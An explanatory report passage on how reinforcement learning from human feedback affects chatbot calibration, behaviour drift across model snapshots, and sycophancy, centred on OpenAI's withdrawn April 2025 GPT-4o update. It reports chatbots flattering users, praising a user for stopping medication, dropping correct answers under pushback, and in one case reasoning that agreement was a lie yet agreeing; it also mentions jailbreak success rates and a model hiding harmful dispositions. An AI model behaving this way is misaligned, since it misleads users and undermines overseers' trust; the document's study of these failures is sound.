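Before training, confidence equals accuracy in both bins, so the ECE is 0. Afterwards it is $0.6 \times 0.09 + 0.4 \times 0.20 = 0.134$. Accuracy is 74% both times, so an exam score would be the same. For GPT-4, OpenAI reported an ECE of 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it, which means the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from less than 1 percentage point to about 7.

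Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out weaknesses of ECE in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. The result depends on how the evaluator chooses the bins, and a model can get a perfect score by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If the model in the table had given 74% confidence to every answer, its ECE would be 0, but its confidence would be useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

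OpenAI's plots cover only these probabilities, which chatbot users don't normally see. Users read the text, in which the model may say it is 80% sure, hedge, or just sound certain. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can be well calibrated in its probabilities and badly calibrated in its words, or the other way round.

### Why a reward can damage it

Pretraining encourages calibration because of the way it penalises errors. Take a kind of question where, as far as the model can tell, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. If the model gives A a probability of $q$, its average loss in predicting the right answer is

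$$-0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log (1-q)$$

The slope is zero when $0.7/q = 0.3/(1-q)$, so the loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$. The model gets the lowest loss by giving each answer the probability that the answer is right. Statisticians call a loss with this property "proper".

Now reward the model with 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Its average reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

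This keeps rising until $q = 1$. A model that picks A 70% of the time scores 0.58 points on average, and one that always picks A scores 0.70, so keeping any probability on B lowers the average score.

The KL penalty only partly restrains the policy. The formula for InstructGPT's ideal policy multiplies the 7:3 odds by $e^{0.4/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.2$, the odds become about 17:1, so the model picks A 95% of the time, although A is still right only 70% of the time. With InstructGPT's own setting of $\beta = 0.02$, it would pick A practically every time.

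The reward in this example is perfectly accurate, so reinforcement learning can harm calibration even if raters never make a mistake. If raters also prefer answers that sound confident, the model has a further incentive to produce them.

The lost calibration may be fairly easy to recover from the probabilities. In the example, dividing the logarithm of the odds by 3.4 turns 95% back into 70%. On questions where A is right 90% of the time, training would raise the model's confidence to 99.8%, and the same division would lower it to 86%, close to 90%. This method is called temperature scaling, and developers fit the divisor on questions with known answers. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses it as a baseline for repairing four open models that are badly calibrated after RLHF or related training. But temperature scaling adjusts probabilities that a chatbot's users don't see, and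 wouldn't by itself make the text sound less certain.

### What later work found

The cleanest later test compares three versions of one model, Mistral 7B. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that the base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version further trained with direct preference optimisation, which was significantly miscalibrated. The paper gives the explanation above, that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use a proper loss and preference training doesn't. However, base models became underconfident when they reasoned before answering maths questions.

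*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1. Putting the questions in the chat format these models normally receive added another 2.7 points to ECE. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of other kinds of tuning, but it does test models in the form most people use.

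*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that the chat model's answers depended more on how a question was worded. The base model was already well calibrated on a single wording.

Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers has a more complicated effect. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one Qwen model on the same maths problems by different methods. They then measured whether the model was more confident on the problems it went on to solve. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Before reasoning, the original model scored 0.59 and the copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.32, so that copy tended to be more confident about problems it would get wrong.

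This copy's confidence after reasoning was the most useful of all. When Li and colleagues had it solve each problem many times and took a majority vote, it got 57.4% right. Counting only the most confident tenth of its solutions raised this to 62.8%, but the same filter lowered the score of the copy trained by imitation from 59.8% to 54.4%. These tests measure how well confidence ranks problems and solutions, so they don't show whether 90% confidence means being right 90% of the time.

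Nobody outside the companies can repeat OpenAI's comparison on today's leading models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each report has dozens of test results, but none gives a calibration figure.

### March against June

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested the snapshots that OpenAI had fixed in March and June, using OpenAI's programming interface and the default system prompt. The final version of their paper covers eight tasks:

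| Task and measure | Questions | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite: correct | 1,000 | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers": correct | 500 | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions: answered directly | 100 | 21.0% → 5.0% | 2.0% → 8.0% |
| Opinion survey: answered | 1,506 | 97.6% → 22.1% | 94.3% → 96.7% |
| Questions needing several look-ups: exact match | 7,405 | 1.2% → 37.8% | 22.8% → 14.0% |
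| Programming: runs and passes as submitted | 50 | 52.0% → 10.0% | 22.0% → 2.0% |
| US medical licensing exam: correct | 340 | 86.6% → 82.1% | 54.3% → 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles: exact match | 467 | 24.6% → 27.2% | 10.9% → 14.3% |

Some of the changes look like decisions about how the chatbot should behave. Asked whether the United States would matter more or less in 30 years, GPT-4 picked an option in March but replied in June that it had no personal opinions. Its refusals of sensitive questions also became much shorter, and a well-known trick for getting round them worked 31% of the time in June, down from 78% in March.

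Chen and colleagues also gave the opinion survey twice to the same version of GPT-3.5 to measure how much its answers vary by chance. The March version changed 2.8% of its answers and the June version changed 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, far more than chance variation would produce.

The prime number test got the most attention. In the first version of the paper, from July 2023, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American reported. All 500 numbers in that test were prime. The final version, from October, added 500 composite numbers, and the drop shrank to the one shown in the table.

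### What survives the reply

Soon after the first version appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in AI as Normal Technology that the test included no composite numbers. They tried 500 composites and found that the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always "composite". On a test made up only of primes, this switch from one guess to another looks like a collapse in ability. They also noticed that the March model often set out steps for checking a number without carrying them out. To test 19,997, it listed every prime it would have to divide by, skipped the divisions and answered that the number was prime.

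In the final paper, the March model got 70% of composites right, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's result, but the two tests used different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 67% of which are even or end in 5. A program that called these composite and everything else prime would score almost 84% on the final test, the same as GPT-4 in March. Chen and colleagues confirm that the March model could handle numbers divisible by 2 or 5, and they found it claiming that 4,323 isn't divisible by 3. So the prime test shows very little about mathematical ability in either month.

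The programming result is weaker still as evidence of decline. Chen and colleagues submitted GPT-4's whole reply to an automatic judge, and the June model had started putting extra text around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the model's attempt to be more helpful had counted against it. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text for their final version, the June model's pass rate rose from 10% to 70%, higher than in March. But if a business had fed the raw reply into other software, its product would still have stopped working.

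The happy number test is harder to dismiss. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because $1^2 + 3^2 = 10$ and $1^2 + 0^2 = 1$. Chen and colleagues asked how many happy numbers there were in a short range, and the right answer varied from 0 to 4. Always answering 1 would score about 33%, so the March model, which scored 84%, must have been working out many of the answers. Chen and colleagues added this test after Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their reply.

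The prompt told the model to think step by step. GPT-4 wrote about 2,160 characters per answer in March but only 10 in June, which is enough for a bare number. Without that instruction, the March version scored 27% and the June version 32%, so the June version was no worse at answering directly. It had stopped following an instruction that raised the March version's score by 57 points.

The June model may well have been able to do the sums with the right prompt. In slides from a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they saw no evidence of lost capability, but that slightly different prompts were needed to bring it out. The medical exam result is consistent with this view, since 4.5 percentage points is only about 15 questions out of 340. Still, a user who kept sending the same prompt got much worse answers, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that this could break products built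 on the model. OpenAI conceded in July that performance on some tasks might have got worse, although most of its measures had improved.

Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, thought users were mostly noticing old flaws as the novelty wore off. He suggested that the lack of release notes might be the more important issue.

### Why nobody outside could blame RLHF

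The June changes could have come from another round of RLHF, supervised fine-tuning on example refusals, or a new default system prompt, since Chen and colleagues left that setting alone. RLHF is a plausible cause because more refusals and fewer opinions are the kind of thing a developer asks raters to reward. OpenAI said it had fine-tuned the June models to call functions in other software, which may have made them quicker to give bare answers. It didn't publish the training data, the rewards or the order of the steps. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, called them "black-box models" in a remark quoted by Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Getting Worse?* (2023).

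People had already made this mistake with an earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-002. OpenAI offered it as one of its InstructGPT models, which were famous for RLHF, so almost everyone assumed it had been trained with RLHF. Researchers who noticed that it gave nearly the same answer over and over discussed this for months as an effect of RLHF.

In late 2022 it emerged that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 with reinforcement learning. It had used supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on answers from other models that labellers had scored 7 out of 7. OpenAI had mentioned this modified method in its InstructGPT announcement that January, but hardly anyone had noticed. The next model, text-davinci-003, was trained with PPO.

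The observations about text-davinci-002 were still correct, and models known to have had RLHF also repeat themselves. The explanation seems to have been wrong, though that isn't quite settled. The top-scoring answers that text-davinci-002 copied came from a mixture of earlier models, and OpenAI didn't say how it had trained those. If some of them had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up the habit from their answers.

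To attribute a change to RLHF, a researcher needs two models that differ only in that step, like the versions of Mistral 7B in the calibration study. OpenAI had such models for GPT-4 and could have published the comparison. Chen and colleagues could not attribute changes to RLHF because they did not know how many differences there were between their two snapshots.

### Chatbots under a fixed name

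Later research has tested models on many more than two dates. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They included questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the news, so changes in those answers would probably come from the system rather than from events. They found slow drifts and sudden jumps, often mild but lasting. Some jumps matched announced updates, and others had no known explanation.

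Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held long simulated conversations with ChatGPT-5 in which the user showed signs of delusion or believed in conspiracies. They tested the same model name through OpenAI's programming interface (API) in August and October 2025, and the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed between the two tests. They also found that the API and the ChatGPT website gave different results on the same day, even though OpenAI describes the API models as the ones behind the website. A study that uses only the API can therefore miss what ordinary users see.

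The most detailed record of this kind is also one of the most recent. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot set-ups the same questions twice a day for 30 days, from September 13 to October 12, 2026. He used the ordinary chat pages and had each chatbot score 40 actions by US presidents and 15 possible reforms. The scores were mostly stable. For most of the set-ups, waiting 25 days changed them less than switching to another company's chatbot on the same day. But there were three exceptions:

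- Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chat service. Comments on the presidents' actions went from about 31 characters to 90, and the chatbot's average confidence in its scores fell from 4.1 to 2.9 out of 5. On the page, the main sign was a renamed option.
- Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the date its knowledge ended, but on six days it said August. On those days its comments were 16% longer and it gave twice as many neutral scores. In the middle of this period it went back to January for one day, and its comments got shorter again. Vasilyev suspects that Anthropic was running a different model or configuration under the same name.
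- Claude Opus 5 gave far more neutral scores on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. At one setting, the share of zeros rose from 0.3% to 8%. Opus 5 returned to normal on the day of the release. The system prompt that Anthropic publishes hadn't changed, and Vasilyev doesn't know the cause.

A new round of RLHF is a poor explanation for the two Claude cases, because companies don't retrain a model and then undo it a day later. They can, however, send users to a different version for a day. Vasilyev found both episodes by looking through his data afterwards, so he may have missed smaller ones.

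In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) reviews studies of deployed models, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Kirgis and colleagues, and criticises them all for not reporting the smallest change they could have detected. He recommends first comparing a model with itself, as Chen and colleagues did with their repeated survey, and, when a test finds no change, stating how large a change it could have missed.

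Kaplan's experiment shows one way a change can stay hidden. He fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When up to three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model answered his test questions about self-interest, human oversight and harmful requests much like a model trained only on correct advice. But when he switched off the reasoning it did before answering, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. If a company trained such a model in March and shortened its reasoning in June to save money, users would notice the change in June and might well blame a new round of training.

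## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

Outside researchers could show that GPT-4 changed in 2023, but they couldn't find out why. Two years later, OpenAI explained a change in GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. It had updated the model and withdrew the update a few days later because it had made the chatbot too sycophantic, meaning too ready to tell users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or candour.

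According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, the rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28 it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version first and paying users later on Tuesday.

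The new system prompt wasn't enough. As OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), system prompts affect a model's output less than post-training does.

Users had noticed the problem almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". When another said he was going to stop taking his medication, the reply began "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged that the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

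### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in May 2024. Each involved new post-training. The company's engineers often test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one model and test that model before release.

The reinforcement learning in these updates combined several rewards, some for correct, helpful or safe answers and others for answers that users liked. The developer decides how much each reward counts, and OpenAI wrote that these weights shape the model's final behaviour.

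The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data, among other things. In OpenAI's "early assessment", each change had looked beneficial on its own but "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when they were combined. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

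InstructGPT learned from rankings by OpenAI's labellers, who compared several answers to a prompt that someone else had usually written. A ChatGPT user who gives a thumbs-up is typically rating a single answer to their own question, and may have been hoping for a particular reply. OpenAI didn't explain how it turned these ratings into a reward, but it presumably trained another model to predict them, since users don't see the answers that a model writes during training.

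It isn't clear how new this use of the ratings was. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of shaping its models, and said that this time the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's longer account, took that account to mean that the company had never used the ratings in this way before. He found that surprising, because OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years.

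The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, wrote that OpenAI's teams had examined the components of the update and found that the problem came from giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's own wording is less definite. Neither account describes an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the new reward, so the explanation is an informed judgement by people who knew how the model was trained, and outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

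### How a change in weights can reverse a default

OpenAI didn't publish how it weighted the reward signals, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose ChatGPT can give a candid answer or an agreeable one, and the starting model gives each half the time. The primary reward is 1 point higher for the candid answer, while the reward from user ratings is 2 points higher for the agreeable one.

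If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings have 0.2, the candid answer has a net advantage of

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$$

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the result is

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.2$$

and the agreeable answer is now ahead. Under the ideal-policy formula from InstructGPT, the odds of a candid answer are $e^{a/\beta}$, where $a$ is its net advantage. With $\beta = 0.2$:

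| Weight on user ratings | Net advantage of candour | Candid answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 88% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 62% |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 27% |

The outcome changes when user ratings have a weight of one third. The developer has changed only the weight of each reward between the rows of the table. People's opinions are the same throughout, and neither reward has become less accurate.

By the same arithmetic, several changes that each look harmless can do harm together. Suppose three separate changes each lower the advantage of candour by 0.2. An engineer who tests any one of them alone finds that the advantage is still 0.2 and 73% of answers are candid, which might seem acceptable in exchange for some other improvement. All three together lower the advantage to −0.2 and the share of candid answers to 27%.

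### Why ratings favour agreement

The example assumes that users prefer agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had already reported evidence of a similar preference among paid raters.

All five assistants were sycophantic. They gave more positive feedback on a poem, argument or maths solution when the user claimed to like it, and more negative feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. They also backed down from correct answers. GPT-4, for example, correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, but apologised and switched to India after the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions in this test. When users suggested a wrong answer while saying they were unsure, accuracy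 fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the real author when asked.

To find out whether human feedback encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues went back to the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected from its crowdworkers. They took 15,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from those features alone:

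$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a sum of named features in place of an unexplained score. It predicted 71.3% of choices in data it hadn't seen, about as many as Anthropic's reward model, which has 52 billion weights.

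Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of whether people chose it. People were also more likely to choose truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. But when the KL penalty is weak, even a slight preference can change a model's default behaviour.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model and human raters would favour replies that agreed with a falsehood. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote or generated three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions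 it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also usually chose the explained correction over the agreeing reply, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

This was a hard test, because the agreeing replies were the ones a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. It was easier in another respect, because the crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves. A ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-down may be reacting to being told they are wrong, so live ratings could favour agreement more than Anthropic's comparisons did, though the experiment doesn't test this.

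Optimising for a reward model didn't always increase sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues instead used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, repetition of mistakes and adoption of users' suggested answers both decreased. The reward model favoured truthfulness as well as agreement.

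### Sycophancy without RLHF

Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute to sycophancy too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) looked for where it begins by testing 13 open models at different stages of training, from base models to finished chatbots.

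The researchers used multiple-choice questions and measured the model's lead, which is how far its own answer was ahead of a particular wrong answer in log-odds. They then inserted a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question and measured how much the lead fell, which they called the push. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

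Counting only switched answers can therefore mislead. Suppose a base model's answer has a lead of 1 and a claim reduces that lead by 1.5, while the finished chatbot's answer has a lead of 4 and the same claim reduces it by 3. Only the base model switches, although the claim influenced the chatbot twice as much.

By this measure, deference to a claim in the prompt came from pretraining. A professor's claim influenced every base model more than an unreliable speaker's did, and the order was the same in the finished chatbots. A model trained to predict human writing would be expected to show this pattern, because professors in that writing are more often right about their subject.

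Giving in to a user's objections during a conversation had a different origin. When the user objected without giving a reason or another answer, base models largely kept their answers. Every post-trained model dropped correct answers more often than its base model did, including those given only supervised fine-tuning. So preference training isn't necessary to produce this behaviour, though it may strengthen it. When the objection named another answer, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than a response to evidence.

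Earlier studies have traced sycophancy to pretraining, instruction tuning or preference training. Yao and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to the practice of counting switched answers. They studied small models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently. Most likely, GPT-4o was already somewhat sycophantic before the April update, and the new mix of rewards made it more so. OpenAI described the updated model as "noticeably more sycophantic", which implies that the earlier version was sycophantic to some degree.

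### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, which it calls offline evaluations. The results for this update were generally good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's safety tests, which could block a release, mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users, and the users in this case weren't malicious.

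OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that one candidate, known internally as HH and later released as the April update, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

This check relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product. In the illustrative example, users rate agreeable answers 2 points higher than candid ones, so a fall in candid answers from 88% to 27% raises the average user rating by about 1.2 points. An A/B test scored on those ratings would have counted the loss of candour as an improvement. Short tests also give people little time to tire of flattery, and OpenAI admitted in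 its first account that it hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

An average rating can also hide a large disagreement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that the test users had liked HH, while OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. Thousands of people may give a thumbs-up to mildly flattering replies to recipe questions, and a single reply praising someone for giving up medication hardly changes the average.

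OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks", did sense that something was wrong. Accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off and worried about its tone, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. The team may have discussed it there without recording a formal objection.

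OpenAI trusted favourable numbers over the impressions of a few experienced people. It later called this decision "the wrong call", and Willison thought it was the biggest mistake of the episode.

### After the rollback

The version that OpenAI restored was GG, an update from late March, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because the same update had improved the model's maths, science and coding, and the company couldn't easily undo the change in personality without losing those improvements.

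The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The withdrawn update can't account for all of these cases, since it was available for only a few days and some of the conversations began earlier. The timing of the crises also doesn't prove that the chatbot caused them.

On May 2 OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. Until then it had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Some outsiders doubted that tests would be enough, and experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy had no easy fix and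 affected the whole industry.

OpenAI changed the reward again for GPT-5, which it released that August. It scored answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real ones and used the score in training. OpenAI reported an average sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers from the fast model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

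The figures from real traffic are more convincing, because a model can learn to score well without becoming less sycophantic. If OpenAI's scorer recognised gushing praise but missed subtler failures to correct the user, training the model to satisfy that scorer would remove only the praise. The traffic figures also depend on a scorer, and OpenAI called them preliminary.

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again on October 3, this time to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped, and answers that fell short of the company's standards became 65 to 80% less common. OpenAI also added a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

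When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it daily. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that these users strongly objected, partly because they found its successor cold.

By September 2026 OpenAI had alignment evaluations that could block a model even from use inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these evaluations and also reports that the model did better than its predecessor on a test of emotional reliance among teenagers. But OpenAI introduced the blocking evaluations as part of tighter security for a model with dangerous hacking abilities, so they aren't good evidence that the company would now hold back a model for being too flattering.

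### Independent tests of later models

Outside researchers still find plenty of sycophancy, but their results depend on how they measure it, so scores from different tests can't be compared directly. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five main ways of measuring it and pointed out that the research didn't check whether people would perceive the answers as sycophantic.

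*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots give in to a persistent user. A language model played someone who is confidently wrong and makes a new argument at every turn, for up to 25 turns. The conversations began with 100 questions containing a false premise and 100 containing a stereotype. The chatbot counted as having given in only if it asserted the user's claim as generally true, so partial concessions didn't count.

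| Model | False premise, within 5 turns | False premise, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |

For each model, the false-premise figures include between two and eight questions where even its first answer didn't give the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, which may have helped its score, although a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. Few users would argue for 25 turns, so the five-turn column is closer to everyday use.

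Lack of knowledge explains little of this behaviour. When Tang and colleagues analysed turns in which a model gave in, the reasoning they could read still contained the correct position in 50 to 89% of cases. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, and maintained this until turn 12. Its reasoning then described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but its reply agreed without one.

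In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured a milder form of sycophancy, in which a chatbot offers more arguments for what the user is already inclined to do than against it. They sent 60 standard messages about economic decisions to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model favoured the user's side on average, and there was no significant trend since 2024. This is consistent with OpenAI's reported improvement, since GPT-5 could have become less flattering while still choosing arguments that suit the user.

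Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment with 1,500 people, who made decisions such as how to invest or how much money to share. Before each decision, participants stated which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. About 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up about a fifth of a standard deviation closer together than people who decided without a chatbot. The advice was slanted but still contained information and counterarguments. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the share of supporting arguments rose to 77% and the moderating effect almost disappeared.

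Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance. OpenAI's test users had reacted to HH in the opposite way. People may want less flattery when deciding how to invest than when talking about their own lives. The experiment's ordinary chatbot may also have already been about as agreeable as its users wanted.

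## How the chatbots of 2026 are trained

InstructGPT's policy learned from one kind of reward, a score based on labellers' rankings. Developers of current chatbots combine such scores with ratings by other models, automatic tests and written marking criteria. They also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, which InstructGPT wasn't trained to do. RLHF in the strict sense, with a reward built on human preferences, is now one part of post-training. It is hard to tell how large that part is for the leading commercial models, because their developers describe the training in only a few paragraphs.

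### What the developers disclose

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, along with a summary of its training data for EU regulators. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra isn't a modified version of an earlier model, and its training data include more than 10 trillion tokens of text. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of the data. OpenAI also used conversations from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, except where users had opted out, and hired experienced professionals to create examples of their work.

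OpenAI's web crawler collected material for Astra until about May 2026, but some of the other data are as recent as August 6, four weeks before the release. Since pretraining takes months, the newest data probably went into post-training. The summary lists the sources of the data but not how OpenAI used them. OpenAI could have used the ChatGPT conversations as text to imitate, as practice prompts for reinforcement learning or as a source of user ratings.

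OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that reinforcement learning teaches its models to produce a long chain of thought, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. The training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. OpenAI also had another model attack Astra with malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents, and trained Astra to resist them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Astra's better conduct to changes ranging from the pretraining data to how answers are graded in reinforcement learning, but does not explain who or what grades them.

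Anthropic discloses a little more about people's role. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on July 24, has a short section on crowd workers, who help improve the models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic (2026) used the same words in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model. So people still choose between Claude's answers. Anthropic doesn't give the number of comparisons, though in 2022 its researchers published a count for every batch. According to both cards, post-training aims to produce an assistant that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

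In 2025, Google listed human preference data among the post-training material for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model came several models before Gemini 4, so the listing is only weak evidence of how Google trains its chatbots now.

### A complete recipe

Olmo 3, the open model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how the parts can fit together. Ettinger and colleagues trained the largest version, which reasons before it answers, in six stages:

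| Stage | Amount of data | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | Mostly web pages, scientific documents and code |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | A richer mix with more maths, code and worked reasoning |
| Long-text training | 100 billion tokens | Long documents |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.3 million examples | Reasoning and answers, mostly written by other models |
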